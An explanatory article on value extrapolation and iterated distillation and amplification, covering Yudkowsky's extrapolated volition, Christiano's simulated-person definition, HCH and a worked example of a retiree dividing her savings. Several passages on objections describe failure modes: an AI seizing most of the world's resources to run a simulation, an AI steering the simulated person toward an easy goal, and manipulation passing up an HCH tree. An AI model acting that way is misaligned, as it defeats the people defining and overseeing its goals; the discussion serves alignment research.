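# Value extrapolation by iterated distillation and amplification

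## What value extrapolation is, and the method proposed for it

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out, from the judgements a person makes now, what they would want if they knew more and thought longer and more clearly. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where "ideal preference" or "full information" theories explain what is valuable in terms of what people would want under better conditions. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up in the 2000s because they needed to say what a very capable AI should aim at, and neither a person's orders nor their habits seemed good enough.

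Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who pioneered training AI on human feedback, proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as a general way to train capable AI that keeps acting in its user's interests. In each round, a person uses AI assistants to answer questions better than they could alone. A new model learns to give those answers quickly and becomes the assistant in the next round. When the questions are about what the user values, IDA is also a way to extrapolate those values.

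### Ana's savings

Suppose that Ana, a retired engineer with two grown children, must say how to divide her savings between her children and a fund for people not yet born, which will spend its money a century from now. An AI will carry out whatever she wants, so the question is what she wants.

If someone asks her, she says half and half. Her bank records suggest that she favours her children more than that, since for twenty years she has helped with their rent and fees and given almost nothing to any cause that will outlast her. Her *considered judgement* on this question is the answer she would give if she knew each child's real circumstances, knew how often such funds survive a century, and had thought for as long as she needed about whether a later life counts for less than an earlier one. It might be half and half again, nine tenths to the children, or a division that would seem odd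 to her today. Her *reflective preferences* are what she would want in general after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through.

We have good reason to look beyond what Ana says and does. Stated preferences often diverge from behaviour, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes this gap as well documented in psychology and behavioural economics. People are also bad at identifying their own reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, retell an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenters then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Very few of the men noticed. Those who missed the switch explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.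 Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn. If Ana says that half and half is "only fair", fairness may or may not be her actual reason.

Ana's behaviour is no more reliable as evidence. People choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and much of what they do is habit. Twenty years of paying rent might show how much Ana cares about her children, or she might have paid because her children asked for help, which unborn people could not do.

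Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, nevertheless starts from people's preferences roughly as they are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the usual standard for an AI with a single user, which is that it should satisfy that user's preferences as far as possible. *Position* (2024), a survey that draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, describes a more demanding standard, under which the AI does what the user would want if rational and informed. The survey notes that researchers would then have to pass the preferences they observe through some corrective filter, which somebody has to specify.

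That demand gives rise to the Value Extrapolation Problem, which has three parts:

1. **Define the target.** Say what makes it true that Ana's considered judgement is one division and not another. How much does she get to learn, who may argue with her, and when does the thinking stop?
2. **Find it out.** Ana will not live long enough to do all that thinking, so someone needs a way to learn or estimate where it would lead.
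3. **Get an AI to act on it.** A correct estimate is of no use to Ana if the AI that moves the money pursues something else.

Solving one part can leave the others unsolved. For example, *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that a definition of the behaviour people want from an AI can succeed as a definition even if nobody could run it because it requires infinite computing power or endless questions to a human. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, divide the field more coarsely, into the normative problem of which values an AI should have and the technical problem of making it act on them. This division can hide the middle part, where IDA can help most.

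Muehlhauser and Helm had a different idea for that part. They cited neuroscience suggesting that several valuation systems in the brain compete to produce a choice. Some merely repeat what worked before, while another deliberates about goals. They suggested that the deliberating system might contain something like a consistent set of preferences, which researchers could extract directly. The studies they cite support the existence of competing systems, but it is a further guess that Ana would side with one of them on reflection. Even a perfect reading of her deliberating system today would not include the arguments she has yet to hear.

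Solving all three parts would still leave open whether Ana's reflective preferences should be followed. She might reasonably ask why a hypothetical woman who has read a thousand books should decide how her money is spent. Philosophers have raised similar objections to idealised selves for decades.

### Extrapolated volition

The best-known account of the target in writing about AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

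In the box example, the better-informed Fred differs so little from the real Fred that the difference is easy to miss. The difference is larger for harder questions. Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, how to program a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer, his answer would depend on the course his life took, and it is unclear whether today's Fred would recognise the person he had become.

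Yudkowsky's formula describes what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they would like to be. An individual like Ana might need all three corrections.

*Knowing more* corrects mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. For example, Ana believes that her daughter is comfortable, but her daughter is in debt.

*Thinking faster* means working out more from the facts one already has. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. Given that week, Ana might notice that she settled on half and half because it was the first split that came to mind, without comparing it to the alternatives.

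*Being more the person one wishes to be* is the contentious one, because it changes desires as well as beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, since a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Similarly, suppose Ana favours the unborn partly because of an old quarrel with her son, but would be ashamed to disinherit anyone out of spite. Extrapolation would then discount the part of her answer that the quarrel explains. Her own desire about her desires justifies this, since she does not want the quarrel to influence her.

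Yudkowsky also offered some rough, ad hoc measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated answer is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Ana would regret either division once she had made it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the present person. At short distance, Ana would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. An extrapolation with more distance and spread should carry less weight as an instruction to act, but even a remote and puzzling future self should keep a strong power to object. Yudkowsky allowed only short distances between human beings, because people extrapolate badly and enjoy controlling each other's lives. If a friend has heard the argument and still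 disagrees, the friend's answer stands.

Applied to all of humanity, the proposal becomes *coherent* extrapolated volition. This version also accounts for how people would have changed by growing up together, and it lets an AI act only where many extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Conflicts between people then matter as well as conflicts within one person, and a strong, clear wish held by a tenth of humanity may block a weak, muddled wish held by the majority.

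Muehlhauser and Helm saw several advantages in building an AI's goals this way. It leaves room for moral progress, whereas a fixed list of values would lock in its writers' beliefs, and reflection may remove some of the contradictions in what people want now. Philosophers use the term *indirect normativity* for the general strategy of giving an AI a procedure that determines the right values instead of the values themselves. People still use the idea, though often loosely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), praised the company's model Claude 3 Opus by saying that a choice between its extrapolated volition and a median human's would be close. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts Yudkowsky's proposal among its forerunners but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint.

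Yudkowsky called the procedure the "dynamic" but did not specify how it would work. He described it as taking in knowledge of Fred's brain and of the world, doing "something complicated", and producing an estimate of Fred's volition. In 2012, Christiano defined the target more exactly, as the output of an imagined process of deliberation. IDA came later, as a procedure that people might actually run.

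### Another use of the term

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses "value extrapolation" in a different sense, to mean extending a value that an AI has learned to situations where the concepts behind it no longer fit. It is a special case of what he calls concept extrapolation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of energy, whose meaning changed slightly with relativity but clearly developed from the earlier one. Other concepts can be extended in more than one way. "It feels hot today" leads both to the physicist's concept of temperature and to the study of how bodies sense heat.

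Armstrong's example for AI is a set of pictures in which smiling faces are captioned "happy" and unsmiling faces "sad". An AI earns reward for pictures labelled happy. As long as face and caption always agree, it makes no difference whether the reward was about the face or the caption. Once the AI can edit captions, the two may no longer match, and Armstrong wants the AI to notice this and produce several candidates for what the reward might have meant.

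Ana could run into this problem too, for example if the fund had to decide whether "people not yet born" includes conscious machines. But her original difficulty is that she has not finished thinking, and that would remain even if the world never changed and every word kept its meaning.

### Imitation, reward and the tasks that defeat both

Training a model on Ana would require a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing. People usually supply one in either of two ways. In training by imitation, a person performs the task many times and the model learns to produce what the person would have produced. In training by reward, each of the model's attempts gets a score, and training adjusts the model to score higher. Where no formula can give the score, people compare two answers and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that these choices serve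 as an indirect measure of a goal that nobody can write down.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which Christiano wrote with Dario Amodei, points out that some tasks, such as designing a transit system, are too complicated for a person to perform or judge. An appendix to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) works through the choice between two such designs. A model that imitates human judgements will reproduce them, even though they may be far from the best. Waiting to see which system serves its city better would provide an excellent signal, but each data point would take ten years.

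Imitation and reward are both less suited to Ana's question. Imitation would reproduce her answer of "half and half", including the influence of her mistake about her daughter and her quarrel with her son. Reward would favour whichever answer she likes after a few minutes' reading, which could be a persuasive answer that she would not accept after a year. Waiting would not help either, because the beneficiaries will not exist for decades, and even a full record of their lives would not show how Ana would have weighed them against her children.

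### The loop, and the analogy with AlphaGo Zero

IDA tries to manufacture the missing signal out of judgements that a person *can* make. Write H for the person, here Ana, and A(0) for a first model that has learned to answer simple questions roughly as she would. Ana takes a hard question, breaks off smaller ones, hands these to many copies of A(0), and puts their replies together into an answer better than she or A(0) could give alone in the same time. This is *amplification*, and Amplify(H, A(0)) stands for the whole arrangement of Ana and her assistants. It is slow and expensive, so the next step, *distillation*, trains a new model A(1) to give the same answers directly. Ana then works with copies of A(1) on harder questions, and so on:

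A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n)))

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, observes that the human, H, appears in every round and so always takes part in making the next model. The scheme assumes that Ana can recognise useful parts of a question she could not answer whole. OpenAI's announcement states this assumption and a second one, that a person can do very small instances of the task unaided. In the transit example, whoever combines the answers about usefulness, cost and risk must make value judgements about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* expresses the hope that the model will learn these judgements while it learns to make sophisticated decisions. Ana must also answer a smaller question in that example, about how much the people concerned care, for its own sake, about *when* a benefit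 arrives.

Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains the loop by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of strategy and took three days to find advanced strategies that human players had never discovered, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). As Christiano's post describes, the program learns two functions of the board position, *p*, which predicts the move it will eventually choose, and *v*, which predicts who will win. It chooses each move by running 1,600 steps of tree search, exploring possible continuations with *p* and *v* as guides, rather than playing *p*'s prediction directly. Then it trains *p* to predict the chosen move without the search. A better *p* makes the next search stronger, which gives *p* better moves to predict.

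In IDA, the model A takes the place of *p*, and Ana with her assistants takes the place of the search. Both processes move towards a fixed point, where the model has nothing more to learn. For *p*, this is when it already predicts what the search would choose; for A, it is when it answers as Ana would with copies of A to help her. The ideal version, in which Ana consults copies of herself who can consult further copies, is called HCH. Christiano replaced the search for safety reasons. Tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would pursue that goal whether or not it captured what people care about, whereas letting a well-disposed model "think longer" might make it both more capable and better aligned.

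The analogy is weaker when it comes to the source of the training signal. Every game of Go ends with a winner, even if both sides move at random, as a commenter noted under Christiano's post, so *v* always has a real outcome to learn from. OpenAI's announcement draws a similar contrast between AlphaGo Zero's method, which reinforces an existing training signal, and iterated amplification, which has to build one from scratch. Ana's savings will never produce a final score, and the only standard the loop offers for A(5) is the answers Ana gives while working with copies of A(4).

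## Defining a person's considered judgement as a calculation

Years before he proposed the loop, Christiano looked for a standard that would not depend on any trained model. He relied on the fact that people can define a quantity exactly without being able to work it out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post that criticises his approach, gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could list those primes, but there is only one right answer. Someone could define Ana's considered judgement in the same way, by describing a calculation in enough detail to fix its result. During the calculation, Ana, or a model of her, would decide how much a future life counts, so whoever wrote the description would not have to.

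### The simulated person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) builds the calculation around a simulated person. One of its two inputs is a model of a particular human being. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, researchers would record a real person in great detail, and the model would be the simplest system that matches the record. Countless systems would match any finite record, but requiring the simplest selects one of them, even if nobody understands how the brain produces what the record shows.

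The other input is an exact description of the model's environment. Simulated Ana would have enormous computing power and could make copies of herself. She could spend centuries on moral philosophy, test her conclusions on copies who had not heard the arguments, or set up a research institute staffed entirely by copies of herself.

The output is whatever values she finally settles on. Christiano noted in discussion, however, that the process need only return a single number, which the AI then tries to maximise. That number can depend on the AI's behaviour only if someone inside the simulation works out what happens in the real world and scores it.

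An AI with this goal would not have to run the simulation. It could reason about the likely result, much as we can be confident that Ana would not want her children to starve, however long she thought about it. In *Indirect decision theory*, another of his posts, Christiano defines the value of an action *a* as

U′(a) = how good the person would judge *a* to be after an idealised process of reflection

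and has the AI choose the action with the highest *expected* value, averaged over the verdicts it thinks possible. To take some invented numbers, suppose the AI gives a 60% chance to a verdict on which Ana would score "nine tenths to the children" at 0.9 and "half and half" at 0.6. It gives a 40% chance to a verdict on which the scores would be 0.2 and 0.7. The expected scores are then 0.62 for nine tenths and 0.64 for half and half, so the AI should prefer half and half, although Ana would more probably have chosen the other. If holding the money for a year while it learns more would score 0.8 on either verdict, that beats both.

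Christiano chose to score actions instead of whole possible worlds because he thought people might have to become very different before they could judge a whole world, while "actions are close to home". The reflecting person also doesn't have to foresee every consequence. If the AI cannot anticipate that Ana would come to like an action, her liking it makes no difference to what the AI does.

Christiano did not want anyone to run an AI on the 2012 definition, and wrote that it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first exact goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI could pursue it without any caveats and the results would not *obviously* be terrible. The AI might still decide that it had to run the simulation after all, and seize most of the world's resources to do so. Or the simulated person might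 return values close to the right ones but not identical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* invokes Goodhart's law here, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once someone optimises it hard.

Christiano wanted a precise definition so that critics could say exactly which part they objected to. He also thought that researchers who fear a catastrophe should spend their time preventing it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. One commenter found the approach as roundabout as founding a city on the moon to work on global warming. That is a little unfair, since nobody has to build the simulation, but today's researchers can't learn anything from the definition about how Ana should divide her money.

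### Humans consulting HCH

The simulated Ana has to live for centuries in a setting unlike any that a person has experienced. In January 2016 Christiano published a definition in which nobody has to think for long. He republished it on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* by paulfchristiano (2018).

Imagine that Ana has a question-answering machine on her desk. Whatever she types in, the machine returns exactly what Ana would answer if she were asked that question and had such a machine on her desk. The Ana whom the machine imitates can therefore consult an Ana, who can consult an Ana, and so on. Yudkowsky suggested giving the process a recursive acronym, so HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH":

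HCH(q) = H's answer to q when H may consult HCH

HCH is defined in terms of itself, so the chain of questions has to end somewhere. If Ana passes every question straight to the machine, the equation reduces to HCH(q) = HCH(q), which any answer satisfies. The commenter cousin_it raised a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. paulfchristiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution unless every chain of questions ends, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take work.

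The simplest fix is to number the levels. Let HCH₀(q) be Ana's answer when she has no machine, and let HCHₙ(q) be her answer when her machine runs HCHₙ₋₁. Another commenter, Vaniver, would leave the problem to Ana, who answers a question if she can, splits it if she can't, and passes along a note of how far the splitting has gone so that the process doesn't loop. Either way, HCH is a family of definitions, because the answer depends on who the human is and how long each copy has to think.

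The result also depends on how the copies may communicate. In *weak* HCH, every consultation is separate. Ana sends a question and gets an answer, and the copy who wrote it is gone. If she wants to know why that copy expects her son's business to fail, she has to explain everything again to a new copy. In *strong* HCH, she can go back to the same copy. She can also put pointers in her messages, which let the recipient call up a document or another copy when needed.

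The difference affects what HCH can do. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that has run experiments on this kind of reasoning, gives the example of a person who must summarise a book but sees only its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. It notes that splitting questions and using pointers are together computationally universal, meaning that they can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. The drawback of this extra power is that if Ana consults a copy a thousand times and the copy remembers every exchange, the copy's life begins to resemble the long simulated one that HCH was supposed to avoid.

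Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. It is attractive because it needs only a person, a question, a time limit and a rule for consultation, whereas Yudkowsky's formula leaves open how much more Ana should know and how much faster she should think.

HCH also has a form that a real system can copy. Replacing the perfect imitation with the predictions of some algorithm P gives HCHᴾ, which is P's prediction of what the person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Ana can consult a machine that runs P and write an answer for P to learn from. If P had to predict HCH itself, nobody could correct its predictions, because nobody will ever see HCH's answers. The post describes two other versions, one in which a reinforcement learner is trained to produce answers that the person will rate highly and one that uses a market for bets on what the person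 will say.

Another version of the post, *Humans consulting HCH* on the website Arbital, is more critical of the idea, calling it "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals. Working implementations of the model can be no more capable than the algorithm inside them, and Christiano did not know whether they would match it, or whether they would keep reflecting the person's judgement. He saw some tension between capability and reflecting that judgement. If Ana refuses to act on arguments that might mislead her, her answers will stay closer to what she cares about, but she will solve fewer problems than if she acted on every argument. He hoped that a suitably prudent and wise person could manage both.

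If Ana is a decent person, a copy of her who is asked a dull question about rent might realise that her reply could influence a powerful AI, and decide to write about something more important instead. That might be admirable, but a definition of Ana's considered judgement on a question should return an answer to that question.

### 127 years in one-hour pieces

Give each copy of Ana one hour and ten questions, and let the tree run to six levels below the top. The number of copies is

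1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

If each copy thinks for an hour, together they do about 127 years of thinking round the clock, or more than 550 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Yet no copy thinks for more than an hour, because her clock stops while she waits for replies. Nine tenths of the copies are at the bottom and have nobody to consult.

This process and a single Ana who thinks for 127 years both start with the same memories and attachments. Both can look into far more than Ana could in an afternoon, including her children's finances and how often charitable funds survive a century.

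But the long-lived Ana can learn in ways that none of the copies has time for. She could become a competent statistician, get over the quarrel with her son, or come to care about future people after decades of reading about them. The Ana at the top of the tree receives each branch's findings as a written reply, and with ten replies to read in an hour, she can spend at most six minutes on each. Each reply draws on nearly thirteen years of combined thought by 111,111 copies, but she gets the conclusions without much of the understanding that thirteen years of work would have given her. The total also includes an unknown amount of repetition, since copies in different branches can't see each other's work. Vaniver expected that a tree working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

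The copies' short lives protect Ana in one respect. A person who spent a century in a room might lose her mind or drift into views that the original Ana would find repellent, whereas each copy is just Ana during an ordinary hour. But the tree can still go wrong if a copy far down ignores her task and sends up an urgent message for the Ana at the top. If the message is gripping enough, each copy who reads it will pass it on, whether or not it is true. If only one copy in 10,000 wrote such a message, the tree would contain about 111 of them.

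Christiano has said that one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time if all goes well, but nobody knows whether it will. He added that it also isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, or whether such a person would stay trustworthy.

Estimates of what a tree could achieve are guesswork. cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels in total, in which each copy has a day and can ask ten questions. Such a tree has 1.1 billion copies and does about three million years of thinking. paulfchristiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus. Experiments are needed to find out whether real thinking can be divided up this way.

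### Real people in ordinary conditions

Christiano went back to the problem of defining the target in 2021, with two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mainly discuss how to get an AI to report facts that it knows and people can't see, such as that a thief has tampered with the camera pointed at a diamond. In an appendix, they suppose this problem is solved, so that an AI will honestly answer plain questions about what its actions would cause, and ask whether such answers could be enough to define what a person wants.

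Ana can judge how tomorrow has gone, but not what the fund will have achieved in a century. The AI considers many possible futures, most of which contain a version of Ana from tomorrow. Today's Ana asks questions about these versions, such as whether they have eaten or are hurt, and then picks as her delegate the one whose decisions she would most trust. That delegate picks a successor in the same way, and this continues for a very long time. The AI then chooses its action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it. Along the way, the delegates learn enough to have opinions about the far future, and today's Ana defers to them on matters she does not yet understand.

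If the world involves chance, she would choose among probability distributions over delegates, and Christiano and colleagues leave open how to combine the delegates' opinions. She may also choose someone else, for instance when she is about to die. Since Ana is retired and the fund will not spend its money for a century, her chain would soon have to pass to another person. The obvious candidates are her children, who stand to gain from the answer.

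When a reader asked Christiano why he had changed the 2012 version, he gave two reasons. His main concern was that an AI might be very good at acquiring power and still have no idea what a simulated woman with an astronomically large computer would conclude. Predictions about ordinary people are easier, and any AI that makes long-term plans has to be good at predicting the future anyway. He worried less that the people in the 2012 simulation would be very unlike anyone who exists, and might therefore reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. In the new version, the people who deliberate live in the real world under the protection of their AI. Ideally, they can't tell that their opinions are part of a definition.

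The AI would only have to understand that the distant delegates will be unhappy if they end up dead or powerless, not predict in detail what they will want. It therefore keeps people safe, gathers resources for them, and waits for them to make up their minds. Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume that an AI can protect people fairly easily while it gathers influence, that people will be content with a future in which AI mostly waits for them, and that the people are basically reasonable. The same reader doubted that the AI could make even these predictions, because a long chain of choices might lead to a delegate in a very improbable and unfamiliar world. In response, Christiano proposed delegating only to people much like those who will really exist.

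Small mistakes might still add up until the last delegate is someone today's Ana would never have trusted. *Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that ordinary life carries the same risk, because everyone's decisions today affect what kind of person they will be tomorrow. This argument should satisfy anyone who would have trusted Ana to think the question through by herself, but it gives no reason to believe that she would get it right.

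Manipulation is harder to deal with, because Ana may not detect it with her questions about tomorrow. In one example, a brilliant marketer makes a ten-second advertisement, and five years later someone who saw it decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong on any day in between. The proposed defence relies on Ana having no strong preference beforehand about which of many advertisements she sees. In almost all of the futures where she sees a different one, the later Ana thinks the paperclips are a bad idea. If the AI averages over all these futures, the Ana who saw the marketer's advertisement has little effect on the result. This is only the researchers' best current guess, and they expect many complications in making it exact.

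Christiano conceded another weakness, specific to this version. The AI uses the delegates' opinions to choose between possible futures, which gives delegates a strong reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose a later Ana realises that her AI made a bad decision years ago. If she reports it, the AI may choose a different future from the start, and she and everyone she knows will never exist.

### Objections to the simulated versions

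A record of Ana's life shows how she behaves under the conditions of that life. The simplest system that matches the record might act like her for a day but quite unlike her after two hundred years in a simulated room, because the record contains no evidence of how she would behave after that long. Christiano has answered a related worry, that minds are fragile and a small error would ruin the model. He thinks the fragility helps, because a slightly wrong model will soon make predictions that the observations contradict. This is a good answer for errors that show up in the observations, but it doesn't cover errors that would appear only after a century. HCH is less vulnerable to those errors because its copies live for an hour.

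*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a different objection to the model, that every simplification amounts to a moral choice. The author is less charitable when hungry, and so might leave hunger out of the model. But the capacity to suffer hunger may be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. Someone must also choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Ana at thirty, before she had children, might well extrapolate to a different division of the money. The paper allows that such choices might not matter if nearly everyone would eventually reach the same moral view, but considers this too uncertain to risk the future on. When the money is Ana's, the choice of brain is easy. HCH doesn't remove the other choices, since it too needs an Ana of a particular age and a limit on her time.

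Commenters on the 2012 proposal, including Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, discussed whether the AI could influence the person whose verdict defines its goal. This would not require any communication between them. Simulated Ana wants to give the AI a good goal, so she tries to predict what it would do with each candidate goal. If her predictions are accurate, they depend on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that understood this might make its decisions in a way that leads her to give it an easy goal to satisfy.

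One reply is that the simulation should take no outside input and should never run the AI inside itself, which would leave the AI nothing to exploit. But Ana would have good reasons to break this rule, because she can hardly score what the AI does without working out what it does. She may therefore drop this precaution once she believes she understands the danger, and the safety of the arrangement depends on her being right about that.

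Blackmail could work in a similar way. A distant agent could commit to doing something terrible unless Ana's output favours it, and Ana would learn of the threat because she has enough computing power to model that agent. One commenter, who had other doubts about the proposal, pointed out that blackmail endangers any AI that deals with agents able to make binding threats, however its goal is defined. Another, who was considering a variant of the definition, thought that the simulated people could refuse to bargain until they had learned to do it safely. That may be possible, but the definition does not guarantee it.

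Armstrong generalized from such failures. Social pressures among the simulated people might go wrong, he argued, or the ideal surroundings might twist them in ways nobody can yet predict. Since people outside the simulation can describe these failures in advance, he concluded, they must already have some standard by which the output could be mistaken, so the output can't be what *defines* Ana's values.

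The natural reply is that the simulated people can think of the same failures, and can isolate part of their community and watch it for signs of trouble. Armstrong answered that they might miss a problem he had noticed, or notice it only after they had altered themselves. Including many different people would help, but it would also add to the social pressures that had worried him. Another participant suggested that researchers need only work out a core of critical considerations beforehand, and could then trust the process to find the rest. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of human values would supply some of that core directly.

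Armstrong's argument refutes the definition if it is taken literally. If it makes sense to say that simulated Ana came out twisted, then what she reports and what the real Ana would want on reflection are two different things, and her report is at best good evidence of what the real Ana would want. Good evidence may be all that Ana needs, but then somebody has to say how good it is. HCH has the same problem, because a tree that carried a compelling falsehood all the way to the top would still have computed HCH(q) correctly.

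## Amplification: how a person and assistants answer a question about values

*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019; first published in 2016) gives a simple example of a round of amplification. A person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the model, A, can't answer. The person asks A how to measure solubility, and A replies that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

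The person decided what to ask A and what to do with the replies. A could supply both quantities, but the person had to compare them. The person may also use other tools or ignore A, as long as an answer is ready by the deadline, which is twenty seconds in this example and might be eight hours in practice.

Nobody can check Ana's answer the way they could check the answer about sugar, with a jug of water, so the quality of her answer depends on how she splits the question and combines the parts.

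### Ana's question as a tree

Suppose Ana has £400,000 to divide. Her first reaction, half and half, would give the fund £200,000 and each child £100,000. She now has a day and a set of assistants, which can search public records and read the accounts that her daughter has agreed to share. She might split the question like this (the answers are invented):

1. What would more money do for my children?
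   - What does my daughter owe? (factual) *£80,000, mostly on expensive loans.*
   - What does my son owe? (factual) *Only a mortgage, which he can afford.*
   - What would they do with a gift? (predictive) *Your daughter would clear her debts first. After that, each of them would put about £100,000 into a pension, and spend anything further on comforts.*
2. What would the fund do with a pound?
   - How much will it grow in a century? (predictive) *About sevenfold, after inflation and costs.*
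   - How likely is the fund to survive and keep to its purpose? (predictive) *About 30%.*
   - How much good will a pound do then? (predictive) *Perhaps as much as it does for an ordinary person today. This is a guess.*
3. How much do these benefits matter to me?
   - How does clearing a debt compare with giving the same sum to an ordinary person? (evaluative) *It does four times as much good. A pension does as much good as the gift to an ordinary person, and comforts do half as much.*
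   - Does a benefit count for less because the person is born later? (evaluative) *No.*
   - How much more does a benefit count if it goes to my own child? (evaluative) *Three times as much.*

The assistants can draft the evaluative answers too, since they have learned to answer simple questions roughly as Ana would. But two of these answers changed when she looked at them more closely.

The draft answer counted benefits to people born later at half. Ana split the question again and asked whether an injury to a child a hundred years from now would matter less to her if she were certain it would happen. She concluded that it wouldn't. Her reluctance came from doubting that the money would ever arrive, and the 30% already accounts for that doubt.

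The draft answer about Ana's own children was "two to four times". When she asked about each child separately, the answers were four for her daughter and two for her son. The only reason she could find for the difference was the old quarrel, which she would be ashamed to act on, so she settled on three for both.

She then scores each use of a pound and works down the list until the money runs out:

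| Use of the money | Good done per pound | Weight for Ana | Score | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing her daughter's debts | 4 | 3 | 12 | £80,000 |
| Pensions for both children | 1 | 3 | 3 | £200,000 |
| The fund | 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 | £120,000 |
| Comforts for the children | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | £0 |

Her daughter gets £180,000, her son £100,000 and the fund £120,000, so the fund's share falls from 50% to 30%. The fund loses £80,000, the amount of the debt that Ana didn't know about.

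Ana's son gets the same amount as under her first reaction, but only because she noticed the effect of the quarrel. Without that correction, a weight of two would have given his pension a score of 2, just below the fund's 2.1, so he would have received nothing and the fund would have received £220,000. If Ana had kept the draft answer about later lives, the fund would have scored 1.05 and received nothing.

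Ana should worry that small changes alter the result this much. If the fund's chance of surviving were 45% instead of 30%, it would beat the pensions and take £320,000, and no assistant can confidently tell those two chances apart. She could reasonably also ask which of her answers would change the division if they were slightly wrong, and treat the 30% share as a rough guide. She might also decline to answer. The experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* used a hand-written program in place of the person, and it returned a question mark when the replies it got were inconsistent or inconclusive.

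### Value judgements inside the transit example

In the same paper's transit example, one subquestion about cost is how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. It has three parts: the interest rate at which the city could borrow, the return it could earn by using the money elsewhere, and "our intrinsic time preferences".

An economist can look up or estimate the first two. The last is the value question that Ana faced about people born later, and people can easily mistake a market figure for its answer. A city that can borrow at 3% knows what it costs to have money sooner, but it still has to decide whether a passenger in forty years matters less than a passenger today.

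Other value judgements in the transit tree are harder to spot. One instruction is to identify the most important considerations for each group of travellers, such as reliability or cost. Whoever does this has to decide what is important, and a reader may take the resulting list for a finding about buses. Ana's tree has the same weakness. Suppose her son would use extra money to work four days a week and see more of his own children. An assistant that files this under "comforts" has made a moral judgement while making a prediction, and Ana will give that use of the money a weight of one half without knowing what it was.

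According to the paper, a split can be useful even if the copies work one after another and inefficiently. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one alone, the next model can still learn from their answer. But someone has to be able to tell that the joint answer is better. For Ana's savings, only Ana can judge, by comparing the new division with her first reaction and deciding which she trusts more.

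### What amplification can reach

Christiano calls the general problem *capability amplification*. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in response to what it observes. Given a policy A, the task is to use it to build a better policy, A⁺. A⁺ may be much slower than A, perhaps taking a day to answer when A might take a second.

paulfchristiano counts one policy as at least as good as another, written A ⪰ B, if we would be at least as happy with A in any situation that we think might arise in practice. This is a strict test, and many pairs of policies fail it in both directions. If amplification made Ana's assistant better at pensions but clumsier about family quarrels, neither version would count as better. A commenter, Hoagy, suggested comparing policies by how they do on average over the situations we expect. That would make more pairs comparable, but a large gain on pensions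 could then hide a loss on quarrels.

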